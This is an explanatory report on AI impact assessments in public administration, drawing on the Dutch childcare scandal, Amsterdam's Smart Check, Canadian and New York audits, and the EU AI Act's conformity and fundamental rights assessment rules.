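For six in 60, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%. If the rate among all seasonal workers is 6%, the single parents might be no worse off than the rest, or they might face three times the risk. If ten cities pool their results and find 60 false alarms among 600 people, the rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%, so the single parents are almost certainly worse off.

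A test needs roughly 435 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%. Combining characteristics quickly makes groups too small for this. If the city divides its 1,000 seasonal workers by two sexes, four age bands, three nationality groups and whether they are parents, it gets 48 groups of about 21 people each. Even if the program treated all 48 groups alike, tests at the 95% level would still produce two or three apparent differences by chance. The city should therefore name the most important comparisons in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

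If a group is too small to measure, the city can pool several years of data or ask the provider to combine figures from all its customers. It can also make artificial test files, for example by taking 500 real applications, spreading the same yearly income unevenly over the months and checking how many scores rise. This isolates the effect of uneven income without needing many real seasonal workers, but it cannot show how often the program is right. With only six false alarms, someone can also read every file and telephone every family.

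If a family could lose its home because of a mistake, it makes more sense for the city to plan for the upper end of the interval, 20%, until better data arrive. It should not report only "no significant difference".

### Proxies and missing people

Deleting nationality or ethnic origin from a program's data does not stop it from treating people differently on those grounds, because the remaining data may contain *proxies*. A proxy is an apparently neutral feature that is correlated with a protected one, as a postcode often is with ethnic origin. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a review of research on government risk profiling, argues that removing individual proxies is not enough either. Spending patterns, housing situation and missed medical appointments can together carry the same information, because inequality affects so many parts of life.

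An assessor can look for proxies by trying to predict group membership from the program's inputs. If a simple model can predict from income dates and addresses who is a foreign national, the scoring program can in effect make the same distinction. The assessor can then remove or change the suspect features and measure the effect on false alarms and misses. The city did this when it had the program score income over the whole year.

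Amnesty International goes further and concludes that systems for predicting benefit fraud will inevitably discriminate. One reason is that reliable data on fraud hardly exist, so governments train models on substitutes such as honest mistakes in applications. This objection is serious if the city calls its program a fraud detector, but less so if the city only wants to find and correct mistakes. Even then, the records reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate, and more data of the same kind will not remove that bias.

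Some of the people most at risk have no file with the city because they never applied, or gave up when it asked for a document they could not get. To estimate how many there are, the city could compare the number of applicants in each district with the number of households that seem entitled to benefit. It could also count abandoned applications by language or type of income, and ask food banks and debt advisers whom they see. Article 10(2)(h) of the Act requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance, but a company without local knowledge is unlikely to notice that these people are missing.

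### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing for bias by ethnic origin, religion or disability requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. The GDPR classes this information as *special categories* of data and generally prohibits organisations from processing it. Nationality, sex, age and income are outside these categories, so the city can test for differences by these characteristics under the ordinary data protection rules.

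Article 4a of the AI Act, added in July 2026, makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The earlier version, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI. EU legislators explain in Recital 9 that deployers can cause bias too, and that tools outside the high-risk category can do similar harm, for example by scoring applications for permits or licences.

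Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job. The organisation must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not give other parties access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but Article 4a only permits deployers to process the data and expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

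There is a strong privacy objection to this, because the city would be collecting records of the ethnic origin or health of people who depend on it for their rent. A leak could expose them, and a later administration might want to use the records for another purpose. Those with the most reason to distrust the authorities are also the most likely to refuse to answer, so the data could be worst for the groups the test is meant to protect. But a city without such data can still discriminate through proxies, and its victims will find the discrimination much harder to prove.

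The city should probably try all the less sensitive tests first. If it still needs data on origin, a national statistics office that already holds this data could receive the program's scores and return only totals for each group. Bias can come back after a correction, and because of the deletion rule, the city would then have to collect the data again.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known example of what happens when nobody checks for harm to vulnerable people comes from the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to people without it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a low income also counted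 as a risk.

The authorities suspended payments to the parents the model selected and demanded more evidence, often without telling them what was missing. The officials handling a file could not see why its score was high. They also had a perverse incentive, because the authorities had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. A missing signature or a late personal contribution could lead to a demand for a large sum, payable at once. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain.

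Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The tax authorities had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it.

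An assessor could have found the nationality variable by reading the list of inputs, and comparing false alarms by nationality would have shown how many families it affected. But the model was only one cause. Amnesty International also lists harsh recovery rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings, so people would still have been ruined over a missing signature if the variable had been removed. To find these other causes, an assessor would have had to follow a flagged family through the whole procedure and ask how a mistake would affect them.

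### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to identify social assistance applications that deserved investigation. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was mainly to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and less to catch fraudsters. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

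The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. The national Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* lists a DPIA and a human rights assessment among the safeguards. Three employees in turn were to handle a flagged application before anyone rejected it.

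The training data were less promising. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from people caseworkers had already singled out. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, from late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, records the council's objections: using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and the public had too little control over such systems. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on.

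Lighthouse Reports later examined the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and gave them totals. Their results for the original model show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of measure. The miss rates in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

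| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures. On the fourth, the model looks biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on Dutch people were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but the measure understates the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. They were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch, while the ratio on the city's measure was only 1.3.

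These measures cannot all be equal across groups when the groups' true error rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Suppose 120 of 1,000 seasonal workers and 60 of 1,000 other applicants make a mistake. A program finds half the mistakes in each group, and half its flags in each group are wrong. It then wrongly flags 60 of the 880 seasonal workers who made no mistake (6.8%) and 30 of the 940 such applicants in the other group (3.2%). The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet a seasonal worker who made no mistake is about twice as likely to be flagged. Better information, such as income over a whole year, can still reduce false alarms in both groups and narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports' comparison to whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another, is therefore too strong.

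To correct the bias, the team *reweighted* the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. However, the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected that a correction for migrants as a whole might not help migrant women.

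The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Open Research Amsterdam reports instead that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

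The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, but "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose 800 women and 800 men took part, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, almost one time in five. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias between the sexes, but it was unlikely to settle whether there was a moderate one, and even less likely to do so for a smaller group such as migrant mothers.

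In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. No test could have given that certainty, so it would have been more useful for the city to decide in advance the largest difference between groups it would accept, and to run a pilot big enough to detect it.

The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters of the Pulitzer Center story that this was "a bit like no decision". His criticism is reasonable, since the city stopped the model for failing a test that the caseworkers had not passed either. But the model was still not a good replacement,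 because it offered no clear benefit to justify the risk.

Public bodies could also select people for checks at random instead of profiling them. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism, which the Dutch government set up after the childcare scandal, called for a halt to current data-driven profiling. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) presents random samples or full checks as fairer and at least as effective. Amsterdam's pilot cannot confirm that they are as effective, because it compared the model with caseworkers rather than with either alternative. The commission also developed a self-assessment test for discrimination in public bodies, but the home affairs minister declined to make it compulsory, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026).

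### Asking the people affected

Tenants know things that data sets don't contain, such as which letters people are afraid to open and which documents an employer refuses to provide. An organisation can learn these things through interviews, a standing panel, or workshops where people follow a fictional application from start to finish. Amsterdam held ten dialogues with residents and other participants for its general vision on AI, according to Open Research Amsterdam. Open discussions like these are good for finding unexpected concerns, while a standing panel can learn enough to question a particular model.

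The Participation Council shows the value and limits of consultation. Its members identified age as a discriminatory variable before the city had run its first bias test on recent applications, and the city removed it. But on the main question of whether the model should exist, they could only advise, and their answer made no difference for twenty months. Elected city councillors heard of the project only in the month set for the pilot's launch. Critics of consultation call this a formality, because people may improve a plan but not refuse it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. The city should have weighed that fear as evidence, given what had happened to benefit recipients elsewhere in the country.

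In January 2024, two months after the project ended, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. The repealing decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), refers to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not connect the abolition with Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor a year later. The city must give the new council timely information and staff support. It must also expressly weigh the council's advice if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks, but need not follow it. The city's executive appoints the members, and people who served on the old council cannot join. This rule is meant to bring in new people, but it also excludes those who had learned most from Smart Check.

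Members receive an expense allowance, capped at the tax-free amount for volunteers. This helps, but consultants are paid for their time, while a seasonal worker who gives up a shift to read a technical report loses wages. Since October 2025 the city has aimed to give at least six of up to twelve seats to clients or representatives of client organisations, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Others with relevant experience may take the rest. Because representatives count towards the six, the council could meet this target without any member who currently receives benefits.

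For the housing-benefit program, the city could consult tenants before signing the contract, while refusing is still easy, and pay them an hourly rate that does not reduce their benefit. A tenants' union or advice centre could run the meetings, since people may not speak freely to the office that decides on their rent. The panel would also need its own technical adviser and the program's error rates for each group.

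A veto would be hard to justify, because a small panel does not represent every tenant or taxpayer. But the city could commit to answering each objection in writing and to holding a public vote of the elected council if the panel advises against the program. It should also hold the meetings before the season starts, because the people it most needs to hear from will be at work by harvest time.

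## Do impact assessments change what is deployed?

An impact assessment succeeds if people are better off because an organisation carried it out. In the housing-benefit example, the city could test this by counting how many tenants with correct applications received their money late, before and after it changed the program and the payment rule. A completed form is much weaker evidence of success. Some intermediate results are also worth counting, such as when the organisation drops a system, delays it until a fault is fixed, or changes the software or the procedure around it.

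Even these are hard to credit to the assessment. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. During the assessment, a front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot. If a city changes its plans after such an article, it is hard to tell whether the assessment or the article caused the change. Dropping a system may not help anyone either, as when Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. Assessments may also have effects that nobody sees, because officials may never propose a system that they expect to fail.

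A good study would compare similar organisations with and without an assessment, and follow what happens to the people affected. So far, researchers studying AI assessments have mostly counted documents or asked participants what they thought.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada introduced its directive on automated decisions in 2019, but federal departments were slow to start complying. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report from the directive's early days, when departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that wrote the rules. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later put the total at 18. By August 2024 it had reached 22, nearly half of them for immigration systems, according to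 World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

Whether 22 is few depends on how many systems needed an assessment, and that is hard to find out. In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, but this is too low because the register includes early projects and tools that make no decisions about people. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal. If only the other 14%, about 57 systems, had needed an assessment, the share would be 39%.

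Neither percentage is a compliance rate. The register appeared fifteen months after the count of 22, and amendments in 2023 extended the directive to internal services, so some internal systems need an assessment too. Someone would have to check the register entry by entry to work out the compliance rate.

There is less evidence on how complete the assessments are. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. One assessment cannot represent the rest, but others could plausibly share this weakness because the questionnaire awards points for answers. A department can truthfully report that a decision is hard to reverse without working out what would cause the system to make the wrong one.

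Late publication was evidently a concern inside the government. GCcollab's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists the timing of publication among the challenges, along with peer review and the reasons departments give for automating. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that since the 2023 amendments, departments have had to publish the assessment and the findings of any required peer review before launch. It is unclear how often departments published late before the amendments.

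Publishing the assessments has helped at least some people outside government. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses them to understand how the government reached decisions about clients. This help comes only after the decision, and only to people who have a lawyer who knows where to find the assessments.

None of these figures measures how many systems departments changed. Canada's scoring rule rewards safeguards, so departments have a reason to add some while filling in the questionnaire. A researcher could test whether they do by comparing first drafts with final answers, but the directive requires departments to publish only the final results.

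### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex and race, and the employer must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

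*Null Compliance* (2024) is the most careful study of what employers did. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
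|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study cannot show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Employers decide whether their own tools meet this test. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this *null compliance*. Their sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about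 warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits fell below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues), thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the 0.8 test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

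Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half get a bad result. If all 50 with good results publish them, but only two of the others do, the public sees 52 audits, 96% of them favourable, even though no employer has improved its tool. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine for a violation is $547,500 a year, according to the study, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used in a much more expensive discrimination case. Selective publication remains an inference, because the researchers could see only the audits that employers posted.

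Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had refrained from using its automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply, so the law did change what that company deployed in one city. It is unclear whether applicants there were better off, because nobody audits human recruiters for bias under this law.

Two years later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the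 audit, published in December 2025. The department struggled most where employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The students had met the same problem. Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about.

Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. New York's record is therefore better evidence of what happens when hardly anyone enforces a disclosure duty than of what an enforced one could do. It is also a warning for Europe, where private deployers such as banks do not have to publish their fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), so an outsider who finds none cannot tell whether the deployer did one.

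### What happens inside organisations

In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry paid for pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a questionnaire that people with different skills discuss as a team for about five hours. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen of these pilots, whose participants included a tax authority, the military police and several municipalities.

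In the Dutch trial, participants who had doubted the method came away pleased. They had heard why colleagues made certain choices, and external developers said they now understood why the assessment mattered. In some cases the discussion revealed ethical problems so serious that the team had to go back to the people responsible for the system, even though no fundamental right was at stake. These cases are the trial's best sign that an assessment can affect a system, but the findings are mostly impressions and do not include the number of systems that changed.

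Results may be worse elsewhere. All the organisations had volunteered, and the organisers still struggled to find enough. Utrecht University, which ran about half the pilots, had developed the method and offers a course in it. Even with expert help, participants often had no time in the five hours to examine data quality or performance in depth. Some organisations had not worked out beforehand who had ordered the assessment or what decision it was meant to inform. Straatman and colleagues also worry that people will treat the questionnaire as a "checkbox" once they have to complete it.

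The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights studied ordinary practice in 2025 by interviewing providers and deployers of high-risk AI. The interviewees were used to thinking about data protection and, to a lesser extent, discrimination, but few had a systematic way to look for harm to other rights. Interviews like these can reveal gaps in people's knowledge, but not how common the gaps are or whether filling them would make systems safer.

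Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) should be a much richer source, because European organisations have had to do them since 2018. But the GDPR does not require organisations to publish them, so researchers mostly see those that are released voluntarily or that come out in a dispute. The law does have one strong mechanism, which applies when a high risk remains after all the planned measures. The organisation must then consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can forbid it. But the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and if it concludes that the risk is not high, it does not have to consult the authority.

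A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) did not stop South Wales Police from unlawfully using cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had used the cameras since 2017. After a resident brought a legal challenge, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in August 2020 that their use was unlawful. It also found the DPIA inadequate, partly because the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras was compatible with the right to privacy. The force later resumed using them under revised rules.

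### Fifty years of environmental assessments

Environmental impact assessments, used for projects such as dams and roads, have a longer record than AI assessments. Researchers have generally found that they change the design of projects more often than they stop them. A developer might move a road away from a wetland, add a noise barrier or build outside the nesting season. US law illustrates why refusals are rare. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may go ahead with a damaging project if it has properly studied the damage.

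Counting refusals would understate the effect of impact assessments, because a developer who learns of a serious problem early will often redraw the plans or give up before an authority can refuse them. Counting design changes can overstate the effect, because some changes would have happened anyway and some promised measures never get built. Both errors are possible with AI. For example, if a city promises in its FRIA to pay benefits during a check, the promise doesn't help a tenant until the payment system is reprogrammed.

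*Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government literature review covering several kinds of assessment, found complaints in a number of studies that assessments were done after the key policy decisions. In one set of health assessments, some results never reached the decision-makers because the work was not finished in time. The review also found that few studies recorded when the assessments took place, so there is little data on how often they come too late.

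An AI system is easier to change after launch than a road, so a late assessment is less futile and a repeated one more useful. However, a road normally needs a permit, and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does not lead to one. Experience with environmental assessments probably gives fair reason to expect modest changes to AI systems and few cancellations, provided that somebody in authority reads the assessment.

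### Do assessments legitimise decisions already taken?

Critics of impact assessments would say that this proviso is the whole problem. An organisation that has already chosen a system writes the assessment itself, finds the risks manageable, publishes a long document and tells anyone who objects that the matter has been looked into. Such an assessment, they would argue, is worse than useless because it takes up opponents' time and makes a bad system look respectable. Das and colleagues similarly think Canada's register risks offering "visibility without contestability".

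Much of the evidence fits this criticism, including the late assessments in the Scottish review and the Dutch teams that did not know what their work was for. But the South Wales case is a counterexample, because the force's own DPIA became evidence against it. Without a written assessment, the claimant could not have shown in court where the police's reasoning had gone wrong. A document meant to protect an organisation can therefore constrain it, if someone outside can read it and has the power to act.

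Assessments seem to matter most when five conditions hold, and the first is that they start early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher David Collingridge's observation that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it. In the housing-benefit example, the city ran the program on old files before buying it, when it could still ask the company for a different version. After signing a five-year contract, the city would have had to pay for the change or use the program as it was.

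Publication is the next condition, but New York shows that it can backfire. Employers there had to decide where on their own websites to post the audit, and those with bad results had good reason to hide them. A central register with a duty to file makes a missing document easier to notice, but only if the authority knows who should have filed.

The Dutch pilots suggest that an assessment needs a named person who will use it to make a decision. This is the easiest of the conditions to meet but also the least well tested, since it rests on what participants and organisers said afterwards.

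Outside review has somewhat better support. The Comptroller's staff reviewed companies that the city had already checked and found far more possible problems, which suggests that a second review is worthwhile. Finally, assessments need sanctions behind them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises research that found algorithmic impact assessments do not work without a mechanism for holding someone to account. New York could fine employers, but an employer that posted nothing had little reason to expect a fine.

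No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so there is no way to rank them or to say how much each contributes. They are inferences from a handful of cases. Even so, it is worth seeing how many of them the FRIA meets:

| Condition | What the AI Act requires for a FRIA |
|---|---|
| Early start | Completion before first use, which can be after the contract is signed |
| Publication | A summary in the EU database from public authorities; nothing public from private deployers |
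| Named decision-maker | None for the decision to go ahead |
| Outside review | Notification to the market surveillance authority, but no approval |
| Sanction | Left largely to member states: Article 99, as adopted in 2024, sets EU-wide fines for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 but does not list Article 27 |

On paper, then, the FRIA is a weak form of impact assessment. The city can make up for most of its weaknesses by finishing the study before inviting bids, publishing it in full and having the elected council vote on it. But it cannot easily impose a sanction on itself, and a city that takes the other steps voluntarily is probably not the one that poses the greatest risk to tenants.

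### When there will be evidence on FRIAs

There can be no outcome data on mandatory FRIAs before the duty applies in December 2027, and there is little earlier work to draw on. Mantelero points out that companies have considerable experience of human rights assessments, but that little of it concerns AI. Voluntary FRIAs done before the deadline will help improve the template, but they will be biased evidence of what the duty achieves because they will come from organisations that wanted to do one.

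Because of the staggered start, some cities in 2028 and 2029 will be using older benefit software under the grace period, while others will be using newer software and will have had to do a FRIA. Researchers could compare how many correct applications each group of cities delays, and for how long. The comparison would be imperfect, because newer software may simply be better, and providers may have rushed out doubtful products before the rules applied. It would be more convincing if researchers also knew how long tenants in both groups waited before 2028, which cities would have to start recording in 2027.

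## Who should carry out the assessment, and who should check it?

At least five parties could assess the housing-benefit program before the city uses it: the company that made it, the city, an outside firm that one of them pays, a public authority, and researchers or campaigners acting on their own initiative. Those who know the program best usually have the most to lose from a bad result, so each of the five has drawbacks.

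| Assessor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the software and its training data, but little about any one city | Complete for the product | Weak, because a bad result costs sales | To the market surveillance authority, which can order it off the market |
| Deployer | Knows the tenants, the caseworkers and the payment rules | Its own files, and whatever the contract secures | Weak, especially after signing the contract | To voters and courts, if it is a public body |
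| Paid outside assessor | Knows testing methods and has seen similar systems | Whatever the client allows or the law demands | Depends on who chooses and pays it | To the client, and to any authority that accredits or designates it |
| Regulator | Knows the law and sees complaints, but may lack technical staff | Can demand documents and data | Strong towards companies, less so towards other public bodies | To parliament and the courts |
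| Uninvited researchers, journalists and civil society | Often know the people affected | Public information, and whatever people give them | Strong towards the company, though they have funders and causes of their own | Mainly through their reputation |

Paid outside assessors vary the most. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in US sectors from nursing homes to children's toys. An audit is conventionally called *first-party* if a company audits its own product, *second-party* if a customer does it, and *third-party* if a supposedly independent body does. But they argue that a third-party audit may work just like a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what it may see and can ignore the result. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned such an audit, controlled its scope and made people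 sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

Public authorities are more independent, but they can overlook problems too. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST started measuring them only after outside researchers published an audit. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

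In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe similar trade-offs in testing advanced AI models. Companies have the expertise and access but also a conflict of interest, while public bodies are independent but need a lot of money and staff. Grants to third parties encourage new methods but make quality harder to control. They would give public bodies a larger role where both companies and outside evaluators have reasons to be lenient.

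The initial assessment of the housing-benefit program divides fairly naturally between the company, which tests the software, and the city, which studies how it will use it. Deciding who should check their work is harder, and the AI Act mostly relies on self-assessment for this.

### Who checks the product under the AI Act

Article 43 of the Act provides several routes for the conformity assessment, depending on the kind of system.

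| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | The provider alone |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider alone, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Annex III, point 1, if standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
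| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often a notified body |

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments and has notified to the Commission. The city's program does not need one. Its provider uses *internal control*, which means the company does the whole assessment itself.

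The European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out three checks for the company to make. The company verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for matters such as design, testing and record-keeping, complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation. The company can then sign a declaration of conformity and sell the program without any outside review of the documentation.

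Internal control still gives a company some reason to be careful, because the company must keep the documentation for ten years and the market surveillance authority can demand it. But the authority may inspect only after tenants have waited six weeks for their rent money, or not at all.

The rules on biometrics cover systems that recognise people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they use harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and systems that follow them are presumed to comply once the Official Journal has cited them. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for these standards. If neither exists when the rules start to apply, all these providers will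 need a notified body. Whether a face recognition system gets an outside check therefore depends on which standards are available, even though the system is equally dangerous either way. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped these procedures and found that they vary greatly. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well but also have a professional interest in it. They criticised several sector procedures for not requiring an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures.

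The amending regulation seems to have fixed this in July 2026. The new wording of Article 43(3) requires the assessment of a regulated product to also cover the quality management system, both before sale and through later surveillance. Manufacturers can still assess a product themselves if sector law allows it and they apply standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A product that appears in both annexes follows its sector's procedure.

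Jacobs and colleagues also object that the high-risk category under Annex I depends on sector laws that legislators often wrote without AI in mind, and this criticism still holds. For example, a manufacturer of custom-made medical software may not need an outside assessment even if a wrong output could contribute to a patient's death. The software is then not high-risk under Annex I, however much risk the AI adds.

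The Commission could extend outside assessment to the city's program without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it bring points 2 to 8 of Annex III under the procedure that uses notified bodies (European Union, *Article 43*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There will be little evidence on how well internal control works before 2028, because providers do not have to use it until the high-risk rules apply.

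### Who checks the FRIA

The city's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) gets even less scrutiny before use. Article 27(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the deployer to send the completed template with its notification to the market surveillance authority, but sets no waiting period and does not oblige the authority to reply. The city can therefore start scoring applications the day after it notifies the authority, and it should not treat the lack of a reply as approval.

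Other public bodies may take more interest in what the FRIA contains. Article 77 gives powers to national authorities that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Suppose several seasonal workers complain to the national equality body that the city keeps checking them. Under the amended article, the equality body can get the FRIA and the technical documentation from the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work and the matter is within its jurisdiction. Where necessary, the market surveillance authority must request any documents it does not hold from the company or the city without undue delay. The documents must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

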